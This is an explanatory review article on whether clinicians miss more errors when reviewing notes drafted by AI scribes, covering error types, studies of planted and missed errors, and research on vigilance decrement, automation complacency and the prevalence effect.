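# Do clinicians catch fewer errors when they review AI-drafted clinical notes, and how can this be measured?

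## How AI-drafted notes are made and reviewed, and what a fall in detection means

An ambient AI scribe is software that records a medical visit, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft the clinical note. The note covers what the patient reported and what the clinician found and plans to do. US physicians spend about 2.3 hours on documentation for every eight hours of patient care, according to *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026). When a scribe drafts the note, the clinician reads, corrects and signs it before it goes into the patient's record.

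Drafts contain errors, and a few of those errors could hurt someone. Clinicians review the drafts to catch errors before they enter the record, so the detection rate, the share of errors in the drafts that the reviewer notices, is important. A clinician who has read several hundred good drafts may read the next one less carefully. In *Ambient AI Scribes* (2025), the Department of Health in the Australian state of Victoria warns the state's health services that as the tools grow more accurate, clinicians may come to rely on them and overlook what is missing or wrong.

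Scribes have spread unevenly. Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems that introduced scribes between June 2023 and August 2025. About 21% (1,809) adopted one, meaning only that they received access. The share ranged from 7.1% at Mass General Brigham to 63.6% at Yale New Haven Health. Mass General Brigham supplied most of the non-adopters, and without it the overall share is about 45%. About 32% of adopters are known to have used the scribe in at least half of their visits, and excluding the 452 whose usage is unknown raises this to about 43%. Many clinicians who have a scribe therefore still write a good share of their notes without it, so the time since a clinician got access is a poor guide to how many drafts they have reviewed.

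### One visit, from recording to record

In an invented example, a 62-year-old woman sees her family doctor about her blood pressure and a sore knee. The doctor asks for permission to record the conversation and starts the AI scribe. Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, watched clinicians do much the same in an English pilot. The clinicians asked for consent, started the recording, mostly avoided typing, and reviewed the output after the visit. Some used a scribe built into the record system, while others ran one on a phone and pasted the text into the record.

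The doctor finds that her patient's blood pressure is high and looks at the patient's knee. The patient takes 5 mg a day of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. The doctor wonders aloud about 20 mg, then settles on 10 mg. While describing the stairs at home, the patient mentions that she has been short of breath at the top of them for two weeks. The doctor is running late and says she will listen to the patient's chest next time.

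The software now uses speech recognition to turn the audio into a transcript, and then a language model to turn the transcript into a note. *For the record* (2026), a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, distinguishes a transcript, which only has to be faithful to what people said, from a clinical record, which takes judgement about what matters and what can safely be left out. Some products copy passages directly from the transcript. Others, as NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* points out, combine information into new text, so the note can contain sentences that don't match anything anyone said.

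The draft that comes back is tidy and mostly right, but it has three faults. The plan increases lisinopril to 20 mg, the breathlessness is missing, and clear lungs are recorded under "examination" although the doctor never listened to the patient's chest.

Such faults occur in practice. In *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, Bala (2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis in which AI drafts contained a wrong dose of the diabetes drug metformin and an instruction to start aspirin, which nobody had prescribed. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists describe an AI scribe that replaced the name of the stomach drug pantoprazole with the Dutch word for plant care. They also caught a line advising a heart patient to continue chemotherapy, after the patient had talked about a past cancer. *Beyond human ears*, an article on the risks of AI scribes,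 reports that documented failures include records of examinations that never took place.

If the doctor reads the draft at once, she has a fair chance of catching all three faults, but often she can't read it that soon. Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, observe that the review may have to wait until after the consultation, when it relies on the clinician's memory of what people said and meant. Remembering gets harder after several similar patients, or when the review is left until the end of the day. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells users to check every note soon enough for the review to be meaningful, but doesn't specify how soon that is.

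Once the doctor has edited and signed the draft, it becomes her account of the visit. NHS England allows the organisation to delete the recording and transcript at this point, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. The Victorian Department of Health wants them deleted as soon as practicable. There are good privacy reasons for deleting them, but afterwards nobody can compare the note with the visit, including researchers who want to study what the doctor missed.

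Three weeks later a colleague sees the patient. The record shows lisinopril 20 mg, clear lungs and no breathlessness. The colleague may well renew the wrong dose, and has little reason to examine the chest, because the invented examination makes the missing symptom harder to suspect. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that researchers should follow errors beyond the signed note, since later notes, referrals, orders, billing codes and other AI tools all draw on it. The people who later rely on the note were not at the visit, so, as Preston and colleagues remark, they are the least able to work out what happened.

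### Why an omission is harder to see

The line about the lungs is a hallucination, a statement that nothing in the visit or the record supports. The missing breathlessness is an omission, meaning something clinically relevant from the visit that the note lacks. The dose is a factual inaccuracy, because the doctor did raise the lisinopril but the draft has the wrong number. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a comparison of several products, counts inaccuracies and hallucinations separately. But according to *Beyond human ears*, some studies use "hallucination" for factual inaccuracies alone, while others include omissions and clinical inconsistencies, so two published hallucination rates may not measure the same thing.

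These kinds of error differ in how a reviewer can catch them. A false statement is on the page, so reading that the lungs were clear prompts the doctor to ask herself whether she listened to them. The wrong dose is also on the page, but it is harder to notice because 20 mg is an ordinary dose and she remembers saying the number. Nothing in the note reminds her of the breathlessness it left out. To catch that omission, she has to reconstruct the visit from memory, list what belonged in the note, and check for anything missing. Sorin and Klang point out that notes do not show their omissions, and Preston and colleagues expect conspicuous hallucinations to be easier to catch than omissions and small shifts in meaning. This is reasoning about the task, and experiments are needed to show how large the difference is in practice.

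Omissions are also harder to define. Every note leaves out most of what people said, as it should. The breathlessness counts as an omission because a competent colleague would want to know about it, unlike the patient's remarks about her staircase. Sensible clinicians would disagree about many details between those two. A scribe works from sound, so if the doctor presses on the knee and finds it tender but says nothing, the draft will lack the finding, however well the software works. Cresswell and colleagues found that clinicians had to change how they spoke so that the scribe could capture their reasoning.

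### Why safety rests on the review

Health authorities treat an AI scribe's output as a draft and hold the clinician responsible for the final note. The Victorian Department of Health calls the output a "first draft" that the clinician should review comprehensively, and holds whoever signs the note fully responsible for its content. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care takes the same position in its *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) and tells clinicians to check for problems including hallucinations, missing information and too much summarising. NHS England holds the user accountable for accuracy. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs.

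Few safeguards other than the clinician's review would stop a wrong dose. The Australian Commission notes that scribes used for administrative work generally fall outside medical-device regulation in Australia and lack rigorous evidence on safety and performance. Requirements are stricter in England, where NHS England considers that software that summarises with generative AI would likely qualify as a medical device. It expects suppliers on its national registry to hold at least the basic registration with the medicines regulator. But suppliers certify themselves for that registry, and NHS England does only a preliminary check that their evidence is complete. Even a demanding test before purchase would give an average error rate, but only someone who was at the visit can judge whether a particular patient's note has the right dose of lisinopril.

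The same three bodies also list the risk of automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. They therefore depend on the clinician's review while warning that it may weaken.

### The dispute over clinician review

Many authors think clinician review is not a sufficient safeguard. In a JAMA commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) cautioned against relying too heavily on human vigilance to keep medical AI safe, and suggested design strategies to make that vigilance more effective. Later critics are blunter. Toro-Tobon and colleagues contend that having a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and cannot serve as a failsafe. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, describe human oversight of medical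 AI as "symbolic reassurance".

Preston and colleagues argue that making clinicians formally responsible for the risks of AI scribes is different from controlling those risks. They say the draft will usually look broadly accurate, which encourages clinicians to read it quickly. Because the organisation bought the scribe to save time, a slow and careful review also starts to look like a fault in the workflow. They don't expect reminders to help, because research in other industries suggests that neither training nor accountability cures over-reliance on automation. Some of their evidence comes from other kinds of work, though. The studies they cite on clinicians misled by wrong output include diagnostic tasks and the reading of medical images, which differ from checking a note against one's memory of a conversation.

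Others think scribes should be used only if clinicians review the drafts, and that clinicians can do this. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report the results of the Davis pilot in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. They judged most drafts good, but found a small share with errors that risked serious harm and concluded that careful review "remains imperative". Bala, an analyst at a medical billing company, argues that scribes do save time, but only as long as someone still reads the drafts. Medical Protection, which publishes guidance for doctors and dentists, acknowledges that most current frameworks, including its own, rely on a human signature. Cresswell and colleagues note that incomplete and inaccurate entries often compromised clinicians' own records before scribes arrived. Supporters of review can therefore argue that an imperfect review of a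 decent draft might leave patients no worse off.

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen take a middle position. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they think review protects patients when clinicians know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it and can intervene in practice.

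The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Preston and colleagues accept that review may succeed in many cases, and deny only that it is dependable. Taylor and colleagues would probably not claim that a hurried glance is enough. They disagree about whether, a year after an AI scribe is introduced, clinicians in an ordinary clinic read its drafts as carefully as the guidance assumes. The Davis pilot can't settle this because it relied on physicians' ratings of the drafts, so any error that the rating physician missed went uncounted.

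### Three questions about a fall

The claim that clinicians catch fewer errors with AI drafts can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

They may mean that clinicians catch fewer errors in AI drafts than in text that they or their colleagues wrote. This can be true even if detection doesn't change over time. To test it, clinicians would review AI drafts and human-written notes with comparable errors under the same conditions. Clinicians' own notes and their colleagues' notes need separate comparisons, because clinicians remember writing their own notes but weren't at their colleagues' visits.

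Or they may mean that detection falls within a session, so that a clinician reviews the twentieth draft of the evening less well than the second. To measure this, researchers compare early and late drafts in one sitting, with the errors spread so that the late drafts are no harder than the early ones. Psychologists use the term vigilance decrement for a fall in detection over minutes or hours of watching for rare events.

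The third possibility is a fall in detection over weeks and months of use. To find it, researchers have to test the same clinicians repeatedly on notes of equal difficulty and compare them with clinicians who have no scribe, since staff, patients and software also change over that time. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US government body, also uses "vigilance decrement" for clinicians who become less watchful over time because the AI rarely errs. A night's sleep might cure the first kind of decrement but not this one.

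Whether a doctor catches fewer errors in AI drafts than in colleagues' notes is a separate question from whether her detection falls over time, as two hypothetical doctors show. The first catches 60 of every 100 errors in colleagues' notes and 40 of every 100 in AI drafts, both in her first week with the scribe and a year later, so she does worse with AI drafts but has not declined. The second catches 70 of every 100 errors in AI drafts at first and 50 after six months, against a steady 45 in colleagues' notes. His detection in AI drafts has fallen but is still higher than in colleagues' notes. Either doctor might also catch fewer errors late each evening and recover by morning.

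In all of these cases, detection should be measured as the share of errors caught, because even a perfectly attentive doctor will make half as many corrections if better software halves the number of errors in the drafts. A single test of clinicians who have already used a scribe for a year cannot show whether their detection has declined, because nobody knows how they would have scored at the start.

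## What studies have found about missed errors in AI drafts

The most direct evidence that physicians overlook errors in AI drafts comes from patient messages rather than visit notes. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The software drafts a reply to a patient's message, which the physician edits and sends. Joshua Biro and colleagues simulated this task in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area and gave each 18 drafts to review, four of which contained a significant error.

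One draft misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

### How many errors got through

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, a summary written for clinicians, reports that at least 13 of 20 physicians missed each error in AI-drafted replies to patient portal messages, and that the average physician missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts. epocrates, a clinical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 physicians missed each error. Only one physician corrected all four erroneous drafts, and the other 19 each "sent" at least one reply with an error. Afterwards, 75% of the physicians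 rated the drafts as safe to use, and 90% said they trusted them.

Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each erroneous draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four physicians per draft must have edited the reply but left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that the reviewer checked the facts.

Biro and colleagues judged the replies that physicians sent, so their figures don't separate failing to notice an error from choosing not to correct it. A physician who noticed the misspelled drug but decided that the patient would understand it anyway counts as having missed it. Physicians seem less likely to have knowingly left the error in the draft about the child with ketoacidosis, which only five corrected. The figures are also rough, because 13 misses out of 20 would fit a true miss rate from about 43% to 82%.

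These physicians had never met the patients, so they had to judge each draft against the patient's message and their own medical knowledge, whereas a doctor who reviews an AI scribe's note can compare it with her memory of a recent conversation. Having been there might help her catch errors, but overconfidence in her memory might make her miss them. At least two of the four errors were also failures of clinical judgement, which makes the task similar to the trials in which doctors receive wrong diagnostic advice.

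### Why a single session cannot show a decline

Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians became less watchful as they worked. They argue that people grow complacent when a machine is usually right, and that 14 of the 18 drafts had no significant error, which "may have resulted in vigilance decrement". They may be right, but the study's totals can't confirm it, because physicians who missed two thirds of the errors throughout would have produced the same result.

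Telling these apart requires comparing how often physicians caught early and late errors, and this experiment was too small for that. The 20 physicians had four errors each to catch, which gave only 80 chances in total, or 40 in each half of the session. If they had caught 16 of the first 40 and 11 of the last 40, chance could easily explain the difference.

The experiment cannot show that physicians miss more errors in AI drafts than in human writing, because no one answered the same messages without a draft or reviewed replies drafted by a colleague. A busy physician working without an AI draft might also mistake a child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. The experiment covered only one session, so it provides no evidence about months of use. Still, the physicians caught few enough errors to cause concern.

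### Fewer edits and more errors left behind

Researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, compared AI-drafted and physician-written versions of the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that tells what happened during a patient's stay (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*). For each of 100 past admissions to general medicine wards from December 2023, they had the summary written by the patient's own physicians and a new one drafted by an AI tool inside the record system.

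Ten residents (doctors in specialty training) edited the summaries. A resident spent ten minutes reading the patient's record, then had three minutes to improve each summary without knowing whether a physician or the AI had written it. The goal was to make each summary complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulation, the team's word for hallucinations and other erroneous entries.

The residents changed 31.5% of the average AI summary and 44.8% of the average physician summary. Small and colleagues calculated these percentages by counting the single-character changes needed to turn the original into the edited version, then dividing by the length of the longer text. The AI summaries were about a quarter longer before editing, which lowers their percentage. The number of character changes was also lower for the AI summaries (617 against 782), but that difference could easily be due to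 chance.

Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, then compared the edited summaries in pairs, again without knowing whether AI or a physician had written the originals. Two of them judged each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons. They rated the AI-drafted summaries as more complete. They saw no difference in freedom from confabulation in 129 comparisons, preferred the physician-written summary in 52 and preferred the AI-drafted one in 19. In 43 of those 52, they rated the physician-written summary only slightly better.

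Small and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that AI drafts may lead time-pressed clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. William Small, the lead author, told Becker's Hospital Review (*How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*) that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct.

I think the result has a simpler explanation, or at least an equally good one.

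The AI drafts may have contained more errors before review. The tool summarised each clinical note, merged those summaries into daily ones, and wrote the hospital course mostly from the differences between one day and the next. Small and colleagues acknowledge that these summaries of summaries often put events in the wrong order, and the attendings traced many of the confabulations to wrong sequences and awkward wording. Suppose the AI drafts held ten errors and the physicians' summaries four, and the residents caught half of each. Five errors would remain in the AI drafts and two in the physicians' summaries, even though the residents had been equally watchful with both.

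The attendings rated only the edited versions, so nobody can work out what share of the errors the residents removed. The three-minute time limit also matters, because a resident can fix a clumsy sentence in seconds but has to go back to the record to find out whether a scan came before or after an operation. The original authors also had the advantage of having looked after the patients.

Automation bias in the usual sense also doesn't fit the design well. The residents didn't know which summaries came from a machine, so they could defer to the machine only if they recognised its style. Fluent prose might still have made them less careful, but a colleague's fluent prose could have the same effect.

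The NYU comparison therefore does not settle whether clinicians miss more errors in AI drafts than in human writing. It also cannot show whether clinicians catch fewer errors over time, because the team did not compare early edits with late ones. NYU Langone has since linked every fact in its AI summaries to the note it came from. Small says a randomised trial will follow and will measure note quality and time spent on notes.

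### What doctors notice and leave alone

Unlike Biro's experiment, *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) also tested doctors writing without a draft. Nine ophthalmologists at Sankara Eye Hospital in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft from the language model GPT-4o, and another typed instructions telling the model how to revise its draft. This produced 432 answers.

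The doctors left most drafts unchanged. They edited 34 of 144 (23.6%) when they worked on the text directly and 51 of 144 (35.4%) when they gave instructions. Based on the average times, the doctors who edited directly spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged. That is long enough to read about 60 words, so they were not simply approving drafts unread, though the average may hide some very quick approvals.

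In group discussions, several doctors explained what they had let pass. One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in a draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong". He had noticed the difference and chosen not to correct it, so researchers who looked only at his final answer would have recorded a lapse of attention. Others did correct plain mistakes, such as a statement that cataract surgery does not involve putting a needle in the eye.

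Sharma and colleagues see automation bias in the doctors' accounts. The accounts are believable, but the researchers planted no errors, so they couldn't count how many the doctors missed. The number of edits doesn't provide that count, because many edits had other purposes. Across both editing methods, the doctors made 63 deletions of redundant detail, 43 additions and only 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content. Most of their effort went into making answers shorter and better suited to local patients. Hospitals that track how much of each draft their clinicians change can't tell from that figure how many errors were missed either.

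Unlike Biro's results, the safety ratings favored the answers that began as AI drafts. Doctors who did not know how each answer was produced rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as harmful, compared with seven of those edited directly and five of those revised by instruction. The answers written from scratch averaged only 90 characters, against 335 or more for the others, and raters may have marked them down for what they left out. Even so, a doctor can overlook errors in a draft and still send a better answer than she would have written alone, so studies need to measure error detection and patient harm separately.

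One of the ophthalmologists worried that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking". This concerns change over time, which the experiment could not test because each doctor's two sessions did not include comparable sets of errors.

### Who corrected the dictated notes

Supporters of clinician review can point to speech-recognition dictation, which physicians used long before AI scribes. *For the record* cites a fall from 63.6% to 7.8% in the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. The figures come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, and reflect the work of two different reviewers.

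Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated in 2016 at two US health organisations. Software transcribed each dictation, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed the note. The researchers made their own careful transcript of each recording and compared every version with it. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone understood the note and so affect the patient's care.

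| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error (of 217) | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| Signed by the physician | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

Clinically significant errors fell by 447 between the first version and the last. Transcriptionists accounted for 427 of that reduction (about 96%) and physicians for 20. The physicians had far fewer errors left to find, so it is fairer to say that they roughly halved the number of errors that reached them, from 41 to 21. These are net figures, since anyone who edits a note can also introduce an error.

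Physicians' review halved the remaining serious errors, which is useful and shows that review can work. But some physicians clearly didn't read closely. When transcriptionists can't make out a passage, they mark it with a blank and question marks for the physician to fill in. These marks are very easy to see, yet sixteen signed notes still contained them, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

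Nobody knows how many of the software's errors the physicians would have caught without the transcriptionists. If they had removed the same half of its 468 serious errors, about 240 would have reached the record. They might have removed a larger share, because raw speech-recognition output contains a lot of obvious nonsense. In one note, "follow up in 3 to 5 d" had become "neck veins are evaluated". They might also have removed a smaller share, because they would have had many more errors to correct in the same few minutes. Zhou and colleagues warned in 2018 that leaving all the editing to clinicians could increase errors if they lacked the time to review their notes properly.

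With an AI scribe, the clinician usually has to do all the editing, although some services also have a human scribe check the draft. The drafts are also harder to proofread than raw dictation because a language model rarely writes gibberish, so fewer of its mistakes stand out.

Even people looking closely for errors miss some. Two of Zhou's researchers independently marked errors in a sample of 33 notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found. Most of the errors only one of them found were minor changes to ordinary English words. Still, a clinician checking a note from memory at the end of the day is unlikely to catch everything, even if her vigilance hasn't declined.

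The dictation study offers no evidence of a decline in error detection. Each physician's notes went through review once, and the researchers did not track anyone's detection over time or compare dictated notes with typed ones under the same review. They did count errors before and after each reviewer, which few studies do and the NYU comparison did not.

### Planted errors in visit notes

Pilots of AI scribes and similar tools usually ask physicians to report the errors they notice. In the Davis pilot, 31 physicians rated 356 of 7,545 drafts. In a ten-week hospital pilot in 2025, described in *MedAgentBrief*, 11 physicians gave feedback on 100 AI-written hospital summaries and reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. The tool may rarely have hallucinated, or the physicians may have missed hallucinations because they were convincing. To tell which, researchers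 need to know what errors the summaries contain without relying on the physicians' reports, and the surest way is to plant errors in them.

Some researchers have planted errors in simulated visits to test the scribe software. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, medical students acted out five scripted visits in Spanish and English, with 20 deliberate mistakes by the interpreter. Two investigators then checked whether two commercial scribes had carried the mistakes into their notes. No clinician had to catch them. That would have been unusually hard for a doctor who speaks no Spanish, because she would have heard only the interpreter's version, so her memory of the visit would contain the same mistakes as the note.

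*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper about using language models to check AI-written notes, cites a study in which physicians reviewed text with planted omissions and didn't have the source document. They caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions, though the paper notes that people have scored higher on easier tasks. This is close to the third of errors that Biro's physicians dealt with, but that may be a coincidence. A physician without the source is in much the same position as a colleague who reads the note weeks later. The doctor who signs the note could do considerably better because she remembers the visit.

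Software does not yet reliably catch omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the best configurations caught from 24.6% of the planted omissions, with 2.7% of sound notes wrongly flagged, to 36.9%, with 6.2% wrongly flagged.

None of these teams tested the same reviewers on comparable errors at intervals, so their results cannot show whether reviewers catch fewer errors over time.

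There is even less evidence on doctors in training. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, October 2026) reported that no study had measured whether trainees catch errors in AI-generated notes, or whether the notes they sign are accurate. Trainees have strong reasons to rely on an AI scribe. Resident physicians in the five-centre study by Rotenstein and colleagues saved 94 minutes in the record system for every eight hours of scheduled time, compared with 13 minutes for the average adopter. A pilot with 47 trainees at Yale found that their mental workload fell after two months. Neither result shows whether the trainees caught errors in the notes.

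The NYU pilot comes closest to contradicting Raka and colleagues' claim about trainees, since its editors were residents and senior doctors judged the accuracy of their work. It doesn't contradict the claim, though, because the residents edited summaries of past admissions instead of notes on visits they had attended, and nobody counted the errors they caught. Brief searches of PubMed and a preprint server also found no trainee study with planted errors, but they could easily have missed one.

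Raka and colleagues propose to fill the gap with exercises in simulation centres. A trainee would see a simulated patient with the AI scribe running, then correct a draft containing planted omissions, inaccuracies and hallucinations. Instructors would score detection and correction by type of error and compare the results with the trainee's own confidence. Repeating the exercise over several years would show whether detection changes. However, a trainee's scores could rise because she is learning medicine, even though she might have improved more by writing her own notes. Raka and colleagues borrow the term "never-skilling" for this failure to develop an ability. Scores would not necessarily fall, so researchers would need a comparison group of trainees who learned to write notes without the scribe.

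## Why detection might decline, and what each explanation predicts

Long before AI drafted medical notes, psychologists tested people who watched radar screens, searched luggage for knives or read mammograms. They proposed several explanations for why someone might miss more as time goes on, and these predict different patterns of decline.

Detection can fall because a reviewer gets worse at telling wrong text from right, which is a loss of discrimination (d′), or because she tells them apart as well as before but needs more suspicion to flag anything, which is a rise in her response criterion (c). Suppose she catches 70 of 100 errors and wrongly flags 10 of 100 correct statements. If she later catches 50 errors and wrongly flags 4 correct statements, her discrimination has barely changed and she is flagging less. If she catches 50 and still wrongly flags 10, her discrimination has dropped.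 Encouraging her to flag more would help if her criterion had risen, but would mostly add false alarms if her discrimination had dropped.

### Watching for rare signals

In the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book on teamwork under changing workload. In later experiments with other tasks, this decline, called the vigilance decrement, was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

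A half-hour break, a telephone call, or telling the observers how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes a long dispute over whether people lose discrimination or only become more reluctant to respond. In 1977 the psychologist John Swets concluded that they nearly always become more reluctant and only sometimes lose discrimination. Raja Parasuraman argued in 1979 that discrimination falls only when events come quickly and people must compare each one with a standard held in memory. A doctor reviewing a draft compares it with her memory of the visit but sets her own pace, so her task meets only the second condition.

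That slower pace may not protect her. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that discrimination declined in most of them. The tasks most like note review used letters or numbers and required people to compare them with a remembered standard. In those tasks, the decline was no smaller at slow speeds.

A better reason to doubt that Mackworth's result applies to notes is that his double step was over in a moment, while a wrong dose stays on the page until the doctor signs. Donald Broadbent, another early vigilance researcher, concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between brief laboratory signals and medical images, which stay on the screen until the reader moves on.

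### A million mammograms

Breast screening offers a large test with still images and no fixed pace. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed how 360 experts read mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England. Two experts read each woman's images independently. The researchers counted how many women each expert had assessed since their last pause of at least 20 minutes.

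Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no fall in the share of cancers detected as experts read mammograms in runs of up to 200 women. The experts recalled fewer women for further tests, from 4.66% at the start of a run to 3.24% at the 200th woman, and their average reading time fell from 74 seconds to 55. Most of the drop in recalls was among women without cancer. The researchers think the experts became stricter about what counted as suspicious but no worse at telling cancers from normal scans. Recall rates rose after a break, but a short break did not bring them back to their level at the start of the day.

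In half of the trial, the two experts read each batch in opposite orders. Both recalled fewer women as they worked through a batch, so easier cases at the end can't explain the decline.

The result is compatible with a modest decline. Every five further women multiplied the estimated odds of detection by 0.998, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.994 to 1.0008. At the lower limit, the odds would fall by about a fifth over 200 women. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, discussed in the same paper, found that by the hundredth case experts detected about 5% fewer cancers and raised 19% fewer false alarms. It didn't count the cancers that screening missed, so it could not directly measure the share of cancers that experts detected.

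The English experts also chose when to stop, so they could take a break when tired. A doctor with a dozen unsigned notes can stop too, but she will remember less of the visits when she resumes. The experts also had everything they needed in the images, whereas a doctor must notice a symptom that the draft leaves out. These results suggest that note reviewers will show at most a small vigilance decrement within a session, mainly as fewer flags of every kind. The results are not evidence for or against a decline over months.

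### Trusting a machine that is usually right

A slower decline could come from experience with the scribe. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a reliable machine. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately, and proposed a single model of both based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

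Studying note review in a quiet room could give misleading results. A doctor whose only task is to check drafts may catch errors that she would miss between two patients with the phone ringing. To test for complacency, researchers need to give reviewers other work to do at the same time.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, separates two ways a machine can fail after a long run of good performance. The machine can give wrong advice, which can lead to automation bias, or give no advice when it should, which reveals complacency. AI drafts can fail in both ways. In the earlier example, the invented lung examination is wrong advice and the missing breathlessness is missing advice. A note study could copy this design by showing reviewers a run of sound drafts, then giving some a draft with a false statement and others a draft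 with an omission. The first error is especially informative because a reviewer who catches it may check the next few drafts more carefully.

If trust causes the decline, the decline should grow with the number of good drafts a doctor has seen, and rest should not reverse it. She would flag less and also be worse at distinguishing errors from correct statements, since someone who doesn't check a statement can't tell whether it is true. The decline should occur only in text she believes AI wrote. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same note and telling only one group that AI wrote it. Tiredness should affect both groups equally.

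Occasionally handing the task back to people can prevent complacency, according to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which reproduces this and other known findings in a computer simulation. For a doctor, this might mean sometimes writing a note herself.

### When errors become rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. This is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In a later experiment described in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, untrained volunteers missed about 20% of the guns and knives when there were 20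 in 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 in 1,000 bags.

Experts show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the women whose images they read in that period had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that chance could explain.

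In the laboratory, unlike in the clinic, the radiologists also knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues reasonably argue that this should have made the radiologists less careful, so it is unlikely to explain why they missed fewer cancers in the laboratory.

The prevalence effect makes detection decline over time if software improves and errors grow rarer, or while a new user learns how rare they are. Users may learn this quickly. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, gave volunteers 50 practice searches to adjust to rare targets before taking measurements. A doctor with 20 visits a day sees 50 drafts in two and a half days. If she adjusts as quickly, a study that first tests her in the second week would miss the decline and find a steady, low detection rate.

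A lower detection rate does not necessarily mean more errors in the record. At the rates Wolfe and colleagues measured, people doing 1,000 searches would miss 35 of 500 targets (7%) when targets are common and 3 of 10 (30%) when they are rare. Similarly, a more accurate AI scribe could make doctors less watchful and still leave fewer errors in their signed notes.

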